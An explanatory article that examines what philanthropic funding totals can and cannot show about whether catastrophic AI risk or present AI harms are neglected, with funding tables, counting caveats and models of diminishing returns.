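# What funding comparisons can and cannot show about which AI risks are neglected

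## Why do people compare what is spent on different AI risks?

Research and advocacy on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two agendas. One concerns present harms, the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination in hiring or lending, fraud, surveillance and loss of privacy. The other concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or its own actions. Some people and funders work on both. Charitable foundations fund much of this work and have to choose among causes, so supporters of each agenda cite budgets to argue that theirs is underfunded.

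The amount of money at issue is growing with the wealth of the AI companies. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and its rival OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, as reported in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Donors will have to decide how much of that, if any, to spend on reducing each kind of AI risk.

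### What the money pays for

Work on present harms often starts by testing a product already on sale. In an audit called Gender Shades, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The Rockefeller Foundation's *A Call for Centering Focus on People Harmed By AI* recounts that some of it misclassified Black women 35% of the time and white men 1% of the time. Tenants in Brooklyn cited Buolamwini's work when they fought their landlord's plan to install face recognition. She raised their case before Congress in May 2019, and the landlord shelved the plan six months later. In a 2023 interview with The Markup, *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, Buolamwini said that all the US companies she had audited had since stepped back, to varying degrees, from selling face recognition to the police, and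 that more than half a dozen cities had restricted police use of it.

Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that lists the Ford and MacArthur foundations and individual donors as its funders. Both foundations also belong to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. Part of the coalition's first $18 million in grants went to policy research and journalism that hold AI developers and users to account. Other grants in that round pay for public education about AI and for work to help local communities influence AI standards, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*.

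People who work on catastrophic risk focus more on what AI systems might do next. Their largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes several of its grants. One paid for Cybench, a set of tests of how much a new model could help in a cyberattack, which evaluators run before the model's release. Another supported Redwood Research, a group that designs safety protocols meant to hold even if an AI system works against them. Coefficient Giving also funds ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The programme reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in the field.

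### Where the word "neglected" comes from

In the argument over AI funding, "neglected" usually means something narrower than "deserving more care than it gets". This meaning comes from a method some philanthropists use to choose causes. Coefficient Giving devised the method, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, developed it further with researchers at Oxford. The aim is to find the problem on which one more dollar, or one more year of someone's work, would do the most good. Nobody can observe that directly, so the method breaks it into three factors: scale, tractability and neglectedness. Some writers call scale "importance" and tractability "solvability", as Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* notes.

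Scale is the total good that solving a problem would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of cancer, which is larger in scale than malaria because it causes 8% of the world's ill health and malaria causes 2.7%. For a risk that may never come about, scale is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people counts as 10,000 expected deaths.

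Tractability is the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. 80,000 Hours asks what would happen if the present effort doubled. Ageing shows why tractability matters. It accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health, and only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing its physical causes. But many scientists believe prevention is very hard, which is one reason so few attempt it.

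Neglectedness describes how few resources a problem receives. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective giving, defines it as the amount of resources now going to the problem, which literally means the opposite. Low funding suggests that more money would do a lot of good, because of diminishing returns: each further dollar achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of Malaria Consortium, a charity that sends treatments first to the regions where malaria is most common and medicine is scarcest. As it raises more money, it moves on to regions with less malaria, where the same money saves fewer lives.

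This reasoning helped bring donors into AI. Open Philanthropy began work on AI safety in 2015, "when few philanthropists were engaged in the field", according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. But 80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only when other people stay away for bad reasons, such as not valuing those the problem affects. If donors stay away because the problem is small or because they see no way to make progress on it, low spending is no reason to give.

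### From a small total to "underfunded"

The argument considered here is that one AI risk is underfunded because it gets less money than another. It is simpler than the method it comes from.

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving argued that AI safety and security "remains underfunded relative to the scale of the risks", citing a comparison with climate philanthropy. Philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimated was roughly 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

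On the other side, Buolamwini wrote in October 2023 that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her remark includes a causal claim, absent from the climate comparison, that one agenda draws resources and attention away from the other. In a more recent, satirical version, *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a country that spends nearly all its drone-safety money on the danger of superintelligent dogs with thumbs, while the experts on collisions with passenger jets lose their jobs. Greenwood thinks the United States is handling AI in almost exactly this way.

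To get from "less" to "underfunded", a reader has to accept four things that the totals do not establish.

The totals must be complete, but most published figures count only dedicated funding, meaning money given expressly for work on an AI risk. A list of donations leaves out what a civil-rights agency spends on taking a discriminatory lender to court, which reduces a present harm, and what a company pays its own staff to make a model safer, which may reduce a catastrophic one. 80,000 Hours recognises this problem in the case of ageing, where it thinks most progress has probably come from biomedical research with other purposes. It still counts only direct effort under neglectedness and corrects for the rest under tractability, so anyone who quotes the total alone omits the correction. The correction is needed because doubling a small direct budget will solve less of the problem if outsiders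 have already tried the promising approaches.

Returns must also diminish in the same way for both agendas. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours suggests that if two problems are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources, progress on it will be about ten times harder. Particular fields can depart from this pattern, and a very small one, with fewer than about 100 people, may even see increasing returns for a while. The relevant period can also differ. Malaria nets wear out after two years, so the relevant figure is the money spent on them in each two-year period, whereas for a malaria vaccine it is all the research ever done. AI work may well include both kinds, but a comparison of one year's budgets treats them alike. Checking each new hiring tool for bias is a recurring job, while a reliable method for controlling advanced systems might need inventing only once.

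The size of a problem also matters. Suppose that one problem receives $10 million a year and another $100 million, that solving the second would do fifty times as much good, and that doubling the budget would solve the same share of each. Doubling the second budget costs ten times as much and brings fifty times the benefit, so a dollar spent there does five times as much good, even though the problem is far less neglected. For this reason, 80,000 Hours insists on judging scale and neglectedness together and defining the problem the same way for both. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" simply because it covers only the most promising part of global health.

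Scale is also what the two camps disagree about most. In a 2023 essay in Scientific American, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna wrote that the real threats from AI are wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software, and they dismissed its potential to wipe out humanity as imagined. A reader who agrees with them will put the scale of extinction risk near zero, and no funding gap will then make spending on it a good use of money. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, gives great weight to future generations, which makes even a small probability of extinction a very large problem. It acknowledges that people with other values may define scale differently. Coefficient Giving's phrase "relative to the scale of the risks" relies on a judgement of this kind, and the factor of 20 is not evidence for or against that judgement.

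The last assumption is that money measures effort. 80,000 Hours calls an estimate of the resources going to a problem the most objective measure of neglect, but its scoring table lists annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters separately. Some complaints are about attention rather than money. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick worries that the focus on existential risk is crowding out discussion of jobs and schools, a concern that a table of grants would neither support nor refute. Equal sums also do not always buy equal effort. Coefficient Giving observes that a donor's identity affects a group's influence in policy work, so a conservative group gains more from a recognisably conservative funder, and a group working on European policy gains more from a European one.

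### Three different claims

People who cite funding totals tend to run together three claims, which need different evidence.

The claim that little is spent on a risk can be judged true or false once someone has decided what to count and over which period, but it can go out of date quickly. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and will likely exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The Humanity AI foundations have promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

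An AI agenda is underfunded, in the sense used here, if an extra dollar would do more good there than in its alternative use. Saying that too little is spent on it is therefore unclear until the speaker names the alternative. If the alternative is advertising or luxury goods, both AI agendas could easily be underfunded, and their supporters would have no reason to disagree. A problem can also receive little money without being underfunded, if the useful work is already paid for or if nobody knows what to do next.

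"The next dollar should go here" is the most demanding of the claims, and the only one that requires choosing between the agendas. It concerns marginal value, the good done by one more dollar, which can differ widely from the average good done per dollar so far. Mass immunisation of children is among the most effective health programmes, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so 80,000 Hours thinks it less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor. The claim also depends on who is giving, since a donor with unusual contacts or political standing may have options that others lack.

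Coefficient Giving makes all three claims within a few paragraphs of its appeal for more funders. It concludes that it can usually direct outside donors to AI safety grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Only one of its four reasons is that total funding is small. The others are that some good projects fall outside what Good Ventures wants to support, that policy groups need a wider mix of donors, and that a field with one dominant funder inherits that funder's blind spots. Those three could also hold in a well-funded field. The 2–5 times estimate compares AI safety grants with each other, so a donor who wanted to know whether the same money would do more good against lending discrimination or malaria than in AI safety would need a different comparison.

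## What do the current totals say, and how far do they depend on what is counted?

In published figures for late 2026, catastrophic risk receives much more dedicated money than present harms, but the size of the gap is less certain. Reasonable ways of adding up the same donors' figures give a ratio of about 6 to 1 or about 18 to 1, and a few changes in how the money is counted can bring it close to 1 to 1 or push it past 200 to 1.

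### Money for work on catastrophic risk

Coefficient Giving expects to commit at least $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million of that in August, slightly more than the $351 million it committed in all of 2025. Less than half of the 2025 total went to technical research on AI safety, which Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts at $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024.

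Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives a wider view. Manifund runs a website where donors fund individual projects, and it publishes the bulletin for people who seek or give grants. The 1 November 2026 edition has a table showing what each of thirteen funders gave in 2025 and what Manifund expects each to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
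| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund together | 17 | 53 |
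| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The 2026 column is a forecast, and parts of it rest on weak evidence. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, wrote in its hiring material that it aimed to move $200 million. It has since taken that page down, and in a later job advert it said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its interests, which include animal welfare. The growth from 2025 to 2026 is also somewhat overstated, because Astralis, which pools money from donors in several countries, had given more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but its 2025 entry is blank and counts as zero.

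Some money appears in the totals twice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, is sending most of its last $3.7 million through Lightcone Commons and using the rest to start its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Manifund thinks this double counting makes little difference to the overall picture, and a rough check supports this. If every dollar passing through BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund had already appeared in another row, the 2026 total would fall by $68 million, or less than 4%.

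Omissions, by contrast, lower the table's total. It leaves out the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that made about $7 million of grants in 2025, and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which in October 2026 promised computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years to British researchers working on AI safety and security.

### Money for work on present harms

The clearest figure on this side is Humanity AI's $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year if its ten foundations spend it evenly across those years. According to the MacArthur Foundation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund with part of the money, and the foundations give the rest as "aligned" grants from their own budgets.

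The pooled fund's first round was smaller than its headline figure. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for 12 organisations. The other $10 million was for a later open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched on 10 September, with applications due by 21 October.

These sums are minimum estimates of what donors spend on present harms. The $18 million leaves out whatever the ten foundations give directly, and the $500 million leaves out every donor that has not joined them. Neither figure includes the civil-rights agencies and university departments whose ordinary budgets pay for some of the same work. The comparison is therefore uneven, with thirteen funders on one side and one coalition on the other.

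The $500 million is also a rough measure of work on present harms, because Humanity AI covers democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Its largest first-round grant, $3 million, pays for public discussions of AI, beginning in libraries. Kinfolk Tech received $500,000 for work on memory through art and technology, and Student Defense received the same amount for guidance to colleges adopting AI. The four grants most clearly connected to present harms total $2 million and went to the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice and TechEquity, for work on accountability, civil rights and the repair of existing damage.

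The open call is narrower than the coalition's full programme. It covers education, labour and the arts but not security, where the MacArthur Foundation places automated decisions about credit and lending. A strict count would therefore subtract part of the $100 million a year and add outside donors' spending. The published figures do not show which correction is larger.

### The same figures give many ratios

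| Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen funders in 2025: $566 million | One year of Humanity AI's pledge: $100 million | 5.7 to 1 |
| Thirteen funders, expected in 2026: $1,852 million | One year of the pledge: $100 million | 18.5 to 1 |
| Coefficient Giving alone in 2025: $351 million | One year of the pledge: $100 million | 3.5 to 1 |
| Thirteen funders, expected in 2026: $1,852 million | The pooled fund's announced round: $18 million | 103 to 1 |
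| Thirteen funders, expected in 2026: $1,852 million | Grants itemised in that round: $8 million | 232 to 1 |
| Thirteen funders in 2025: $566 million | The whole five-year pledge: $500 million | 1.1 to 1 |

The ratios of 5.7 and 18.5 are the most useful because they compare a year of giving with a year's share of a pledge. But the increase from 5.7 to 18.5 comes entirely from the catastrophic-risk figure. The $100 million is an average, so it would stay the same if Humanity AI's members gave almost nothing in 2025 and a great deal in 2026.

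The ratios above 100 to 1 come from comparing a forecast for a whole field with one round of one fund, and from counting the ten foundations' own grants as zero. The near-parity figure errs in the opposite direction because it compares one year of giving with five years of promises.

### Pledges, commitments and payments

A pledge is a donor's promise to spend a sum, often before anyone has chosen the recipients. A commitment is an agreement to fund a particular grantee. Payment comes later, sometimes over several years.

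The total for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, depends on which stage of funding is counted. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reported that the foundation pledged $1 billion in grants in March 2026. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who is the foundation's head of AI resilience, later wrote that it expected to invest $25 billion in resilience and in curing disease "in the years ahead". According to Manifund, the news site Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the foundation had $815 million in announced commitments, more than $750 million in approved agreements and nearly $200 million in payments. Any of these figures could be quoted accurately, but all of them include money for medical research, which has nothing to do with AI risk.

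Multi-year grants cause a related problem. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Counting both grants in full adds about $138 million to the 2026 total. Spreading them evenly over the years they cover adds only about $58 million, and the ratio of 18.5 to 1 drops to 17.7 to 1. The same correction can't be applied to every grant, because Coefficient Giving gives no period for its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution.

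Manifund's table uses both methods. The German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years for the GTR AI Safety Fund, which Manifund enters as roughly $10 million a year, but it enters Coefficient Giving's grants in full in the year of the award. Spreading a pledge over several years gives a better idea of how much work goes on in a year, while counting it all at once shows how much a field has just secured. Counting Humanity AI's $500 million pledge all at once would give the ratio of 1.1 to 1. That would overstate what groups working on present harms can rely on, because most of the money had no named recipient when the foundations announced it.

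### Grants missing from the public lists

Researchers often build funding totals from donors' public databases, but for Coefficient Giving in 2026 that method would miss most of the money. By autumn, its two relevant funds had listed $287 million of grants for the year, less than the organisation had committed in August alone. Manifund notes that the grants to Resolution and Redwood Research were not listed. Using the $287 million instead of the expected $1 billion would lower the thirteen funders' total for 2026 to $1,139 million and the ratio to 11 to 1.

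There are at least four correct figures for Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025, depending on what is counted. Technical safety research received $157 million. The public list for its main AI fund shows $324 million, and the organisation's own total for technical safety, security and training is $351 million. Manifund uses $409 million, which adds to the $324 million another $85 million from a second fund that covers global catastrophic risks. Using $351 million instead of $409 million would make the 2025 ratio 5.1 to 1.

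Totals for past years can also change. In the second half of September 2026, the second fund's listed total for 2025 dropped from $97 million to $85 million. Manifund says this happened because Coefficient Giving appears to change the dates or categories of some grants after publishing them.

### Programmes that serve both agendas

Manifund counts all of the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million for "AI resilience" as AI safety funding. The programme has four parts. One aims to prevent engineered pandemics, and another aims to keep advanced models under human control. A third protects computer systems, especially at organisations that cannot afford strong defences, and could reduce both ordinary fraud and attacks on critical infrastructure. The fourth supports research on how AI affects young people, which is much closer to the agenda on present harms.

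By 1 November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of grants under this programme, so outsiders could not divide the money between the two totals with any confidence. If the work on young people received a quarter of the $250 million and counted as spending on present harms, the 2026 ratio would fall from 18.5 to 11. If all $250 million counted that way, the ratio would fall to 4.6. The effect is so large because the present-harms total is small: moving $250 million would more than triple it, while reducing the larger total by less than a seventh.

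The foundation's People-First AI Fund fits neither agenda well. It awarded $40.5 million to 208 community groups in December 2025, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, and a further $9.5 million later. In October 2026 it chose another 163 nonprofits to share $50 million. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes them as exploring how AI can help people reach essential services and support the arts and local journalism. Much of that is help with using AI. But Humanity AI also funds work on the arts and journalism, so counting one programme and not the other would be inconsistent without looking at the individual grants. Adding the second $50 million to the present-harms side would give a ratio of 12 to 1.

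Job losses are also hard to classify, in their case because some may already be happening while the largest are still forecasts. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions $200 million that the company has committed to studying and addressing AI's effects on work. None of the ratios above include this money, which is twice Humanity AI's yearly average.

Even a clearly labelled investment in safety can support two causes. Coefficient Giving and its main funding partner, Good Ventures, invest some money in for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity. By default, they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid a financial interest in companies their policy work might affect. Manifund, citing the foundation, reports that by the end of 2027 the sum invested in this way should reach hundreds of millions of dollars, on Coefficient Giving's own forecast.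 An analyst could count that money under AI safety, biosecurity, malaria, or more than one of these.

### Safety work inside companies

Anthropic says it does most of its public-benefit work in-house, including research on AI safety and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because such work has both public and commercial value. Grant totals leave this work out, and the overlap in value makes it hard to price. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably certainly makes it easier to sell and may also make it less dangerous.

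AI companies' internal spending on safety could be large. Coefficient Giving says in its letter that some people it tries to recruit could earn "millions of dollars a year" doing safety work at big AI companies. A hypothetical team of 300 such people at $2 million each would cost $600 million a year, more than the thirteen funders together gave in 2025. Companies also pay people to deal with present harms, for instance by testing products for bias or protecting users' privacy, so leaving out internal budgets lowers both sides of the ratio by unknown amounts.

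An analyst may still have a good reason to leave company work out. A company decides what its own researchers study and publish, and Zaremba argues that model safety also needs independent institutions to evaluate the results. Grant totals are better evidence of how little independent work there is on a risk than of how few people work on it in total. If a researcher left a company to join a nonprofit, the grant total would go up even if her work stayed the same.

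### How quickly a ratio goes out of date

A commonly quoted estimate of spending on AI safety in 2017 is about $9 million. The thirteen funders' expected total for 2026 is roughly 200 times that, so the old figure no longer reflects the size of the field.

Funding totals can go out of date within months. In March 2026 the chief executive of Coefficient Giving warned that its giving on AI might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff were spending time setting up organisations that could use more money later. By September the organisation was on course to nearly triple its AI commitments. The 20 to 1 ratio of climate philanthropy to AI safety funding in its 2025 appeal is also out of date. If climate giving had stayed at its 2023 level, the ratio based on the expected 2026 total for AI safety would be between 5 and 8 to 1, although the two estimates of AI safety funding may not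 cover the same grants.

Anthropic's planned fund could bring larger changes. The fund, which still needs stockholder approval, would start with 5% of the company's shares and could receive another 2% each time the company's value rose by half. The first 5% would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Spending 1% of that in a year would come to $1 billion, as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. Anthropic has named job losses as one possible use but has not decided how to divide the money. Depending on what it chooses, the ratio could grow several times larger or reverse.

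### Safety spending against the cost of building AI

Another common comparison sets safety spending against what companies spend on building AI. Suppose companies spend a round $500 billion a year on data centres, chips and training models. That is about 270 times the $1,852 million expected from the thirteen funders. If companies also spent 1% as much on internal safety work, total safety spending would be almost $7 billion and the ratio would fall to about 73 to 1. Like the comparison between agendas, this one depends heavily on companies' internal safety budgets, which outsiders cannot see.

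Tracked over several years with the same counting method, such a ratio can show whether safety work is keeping pace with the industry. It also gives a sense of who could pay for more safety work. In the example, 0.1% of the development budget would be $500 million, almost as much as all the grants in 2025.

The two kinds of spending also affect each other, because safety groups and AI companies compete for the same researchers and computing power. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. If the industry's growth drives up salaries and computing prices, a fixed safety budget buys less work each year.

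None of this shows how much safety work would be enough. Much of the money spent on building AI goes on buildings, chips and electricity, and the price of a data centre has little to do with what it costs to find a dangerous flaw in a model. Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safer through wiring codes and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. The cost of power stations would be a poor guide to the budget needed for writing a wiring code.

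The comparison also does not describe a choice that donors face. Investors pay for data centres because they expect a return, and a foundation that turns down a safety grant does not spend the money on data centres instead. The ratio is more relevant to a company dividing its own budget or a government considering a levy on AI development.

The 270 to 1 ratio also doesn't help anyone choose between the two agendas. The same $500 billion is 5,000 times Humanity AI's $100 million a year. Anyone who takes 270 to 1 as proof that catastrophic risk is neglected would have to accept 5,000 to 1 as even stronger proof that present harms are neglected.

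## Does a smaller total mean that the next dollar does more good?

A smaller total makes the next dollar more valuable only if returns diminish fast enough and the two problems are otherwise alike. A formula shows where each condition comes in.

### The formula

80,000 Hours writes the good done by an extra dollar as a product of three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

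The ratios measure scale, tractability and neglectedness, respectively. Multiplying them cancels both percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar, or marginal value.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, so solving 1% of it would do 10. The problem receives $10 million a year, and a 1% increase, or $100,000, would solve another 0.1% of it, which does 1 unit of good. If the same problem received $100 million a year and a 1% increase still solved another 0.1% of it, 1 unit of good would cost $1 million.

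The other two ratios may well change. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a heap of rubbish in a back yard. Each load costs about the same to haul away, so if clearing the heap costs $10,000, each dollar removes 0.01% of it. After the first $100, a 1% increase in spending is $1, which removes 0.01% of the heap. After $1,000, a 1% increase is $10, which removes 0.1%. Neglectedness has fallen tenfold and tractability has risen tenfold, so the next dollar does as much as before. The formula always holds, but in this case the value of the next dollar can't be inferred from the small total.

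### When a small total does mean a better dollar

The heuristic works exactly when every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem, however much people have already spent. The good done then follows a logarithmic curve:

good done = S·k·ln(R) + a constant

Here S is scale, k is tractability, R is the resources spent and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling R always adds S·k·ln(2), or about 0.69·S·k. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that the value of the next dollar is the slope of the curve, S·k/R. If two problems have the same S and k, the next dollar does twice as much good on the one that receives half as much money.

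The value of k depends on what a doubling would achieve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a doubling might reduce the damage by 10–100% where progress is easy and by only 1% where it is slow. Those figures put k between about 0.014 and 1.4.

In essays for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields made up of many separate problems. It applies only if the costs of solving the problems vary widely, cost and benefit are not strongly linked, and no single discovery matters far more than the rest. Suppose a field has ten possible projects costing $100,000 each, ten costing $1 million each and ten costing $10 million each, all equally useful. If people start with the cheapest, they finish the first ten for $1 million, the next ten for another $10 million and the last ten for another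 $100 million. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore buys about the same benefit.

The pattern partly holds even when nobody knows which projects are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all the unsolved ones at once. As total resources rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, close to the fifth that logarithmic returns would give. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns, because few problems remained and each received more of the effort.

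Spending on drug research has grown exponentially while the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen at a steady rate, as would happen if returns were logarithmic, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that the pattern may have other causes. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of leading contributors to a mature field grew with the logarithm of its total number of contributors. In young fields it grew with the square root, which flattens more slowly.

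That difference matters for AI because both agendas are young. The 2026 forecast suggests a funding gap of 18.5 to 1. If the two agendas had equal scale and tractability, the next dollar would be 18.5 times as valuable in the smaller field under logarithmic returns, but only 4.3 times as valuable under square-root returns. Cotton-Barratt points out that counting leading contributors is an uncertain way to measure progress, so the square-root result is more a reason for caution about the 18.5 figure than a replacement for it.

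### The best division of money is usually unequal

Suppose two problems share a budget of $100 million and returns are logarithmic. Solving problem A would do 1,000 units of good and solving problem B would do 4,000. If k is 0.1 for both, S·k is 100 for A and 400 for B.

| Money for A | Money for B | Marginal value in A (units per $1 million) | Marginal value in B (units per $1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
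| $10 million | $90 million | 10 | 4.4 |
| $20 million | $80 million | 5 | 5 |
| $50 million | $50 million | 2 | 8 |

When A has $10 million, it is underfunded. When it has $20 million, it still gets only a quarter as much as B, but moving money between them in either direction would do harm. With an even split, the next dollar does less good in A than it would under the other two splits, and only a quarter of the good it would do in B.

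The best division is the one at which marginal values are equal, because otherwise someone could do more good by moving a dollar from the lower to the higher. Setting S₁k₁/R₁ equal to S₂k₂/R₂ gives:

R₁/R₂ = S₁k₁/S₂k₂

Each problem's share of the money should therefore match its share of the total S·k. If returns grow with the square root of spending, the best division is even more unequal. A problem on which any given sum does four times as much good as it would on another should receive sixteen times as much money.

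Under logarithmic returns, a funding ratio of 18.5 to 1 is right if S·k for catastrophic risk is 18.5 times S·k for present harms. Someone who thinks it is 100 times as large should want to move money towards catastrophic risk, even though that agenda already receives far more, while someone who thinks the two are equal should want to move money towards present harms. Both can accept the same funding totals and the same theory. How to estimate S is a separate problem.

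*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that tractability varies less than people suppose. In its baseline case, doubling the resources spent on a problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to make the same progress. According to the essay, even founding a colony on Mars is probably easier than that. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such opportunities are rare among large, neglected problems.

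If this is right, scale and spending should dominate comparisons between problems that differ by factors of thousands. It helps less in comparing the two AI agendas, because their tractability could still differ by a factor of up to 100, more than enough to outweigh a funding gap of 6 to 1 or 18 to 1.

### Start-up costs and rising returns

The first dollars in an empty field may do very little. The forum post *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) describes problems in animal welfare that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. A newcomer has to build up the knowledge from scratch and then probably start an organisation in which every employee is a beginner, so the lack of competition is less of an advantage than it first seemed.

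Suppose it costs $2 million to get that far, and each dollar afterwards does three times as much good as a dollar in an established field. A grant of $500,000 would achieve nothing by itself, while a grant of $5 million would do as much good as $9 million in the established field. For this reason, a comment on *A cause can be too neglected* suggests that donors should assess neglectedness for an investment of a particular size. A large foundation and a small donor could rightly make different decisions about the same empty field.

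Small donors also have to spend time up front to find a good grant. *Concave and convex altruism* gives this as one reason for donor lotteries, in which people pool their money and draw lots to decide who will direct it. The winner directs enough money to justify weeks of research, which would not make sense for each donor separately.

Feng goes further and argues that returns in most real cases follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first, then each dollar does more than the last, and eventually returns diminish. Benefits can grow as more people adopt a technology or rule, and organisations improve with practice. His main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. He thinks a donor who avoided solar as too crowded would miss the steep part of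 the curve.

The solar example gives Feng's case less support than it seems to. A field can have plenty of room to expand and still have diminishing returns, and a donor's grant is tiny beside $386 billion. Solar costs do fall as manufacturers gain experience, but Cotton-Barratt treats that kind of pattern as a result of logarithmic returns. Each doubling of production tends to cut unit costs by a fixed percentage, so each further cut takes more production than the last. Feng's case is stronger where a field must reach a certain size before it works, as with the laboratories and factories needed to produce meat substitutes cheaply.

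Rising returns could also last longer in charity than in business. A company whose costs fall as it grows can cut its prices, win customers from its rivals and keep growing until the advantage runs out. A charity that becomes more effective as it grows can keep growing only if donors notice and give more. A small field may therefore stay for years at a size where an extra dollar does more good than it would if the field were either smaller or larger.

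### Problems that pay off only at the end

For some problems, nearly all the value comes when the work is finished. A railway that stops short of the next town is of little use. If a line costs $100 million and other donors will spend $95 million, the last $5 million completes it and secures the value of the whole railway. If they will spend only $20 million, the same $5 million is wasted. The next contribution is more valuable here when the total is larger.

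Politics has similar thresholds. Suppose a bill has 40 of the 51 votes it needs, and each further vote takes $100,000 of campaigning to win. The first $1 million wins ten votes but leaves the bill one vote short. The next $100,000 passes it, and any campaigning after that is useless.

Usually nobody knows where the threshold is, and this uncertainty can bring the logarithmic rule back. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses a simple model in which a critical amount of resources, D, solves the problem completely. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* takes up the case in which D could lie anywhere between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain it. If others will spend z₀, the chance that raising the total to z₁ makes the difference is:

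ln(z₁/z₀) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose D lies between $10 million and $10 billion and is equally likely to fall within any doubling of that range. A donor who adds $50 million to an existing $50 million has a 10% chance of carrying the total past D. If the existing total is $500 million, the chance is 1.4%. The donation is again more likely to succeed where the total is smaller, although the donor will probably see no result in either case.

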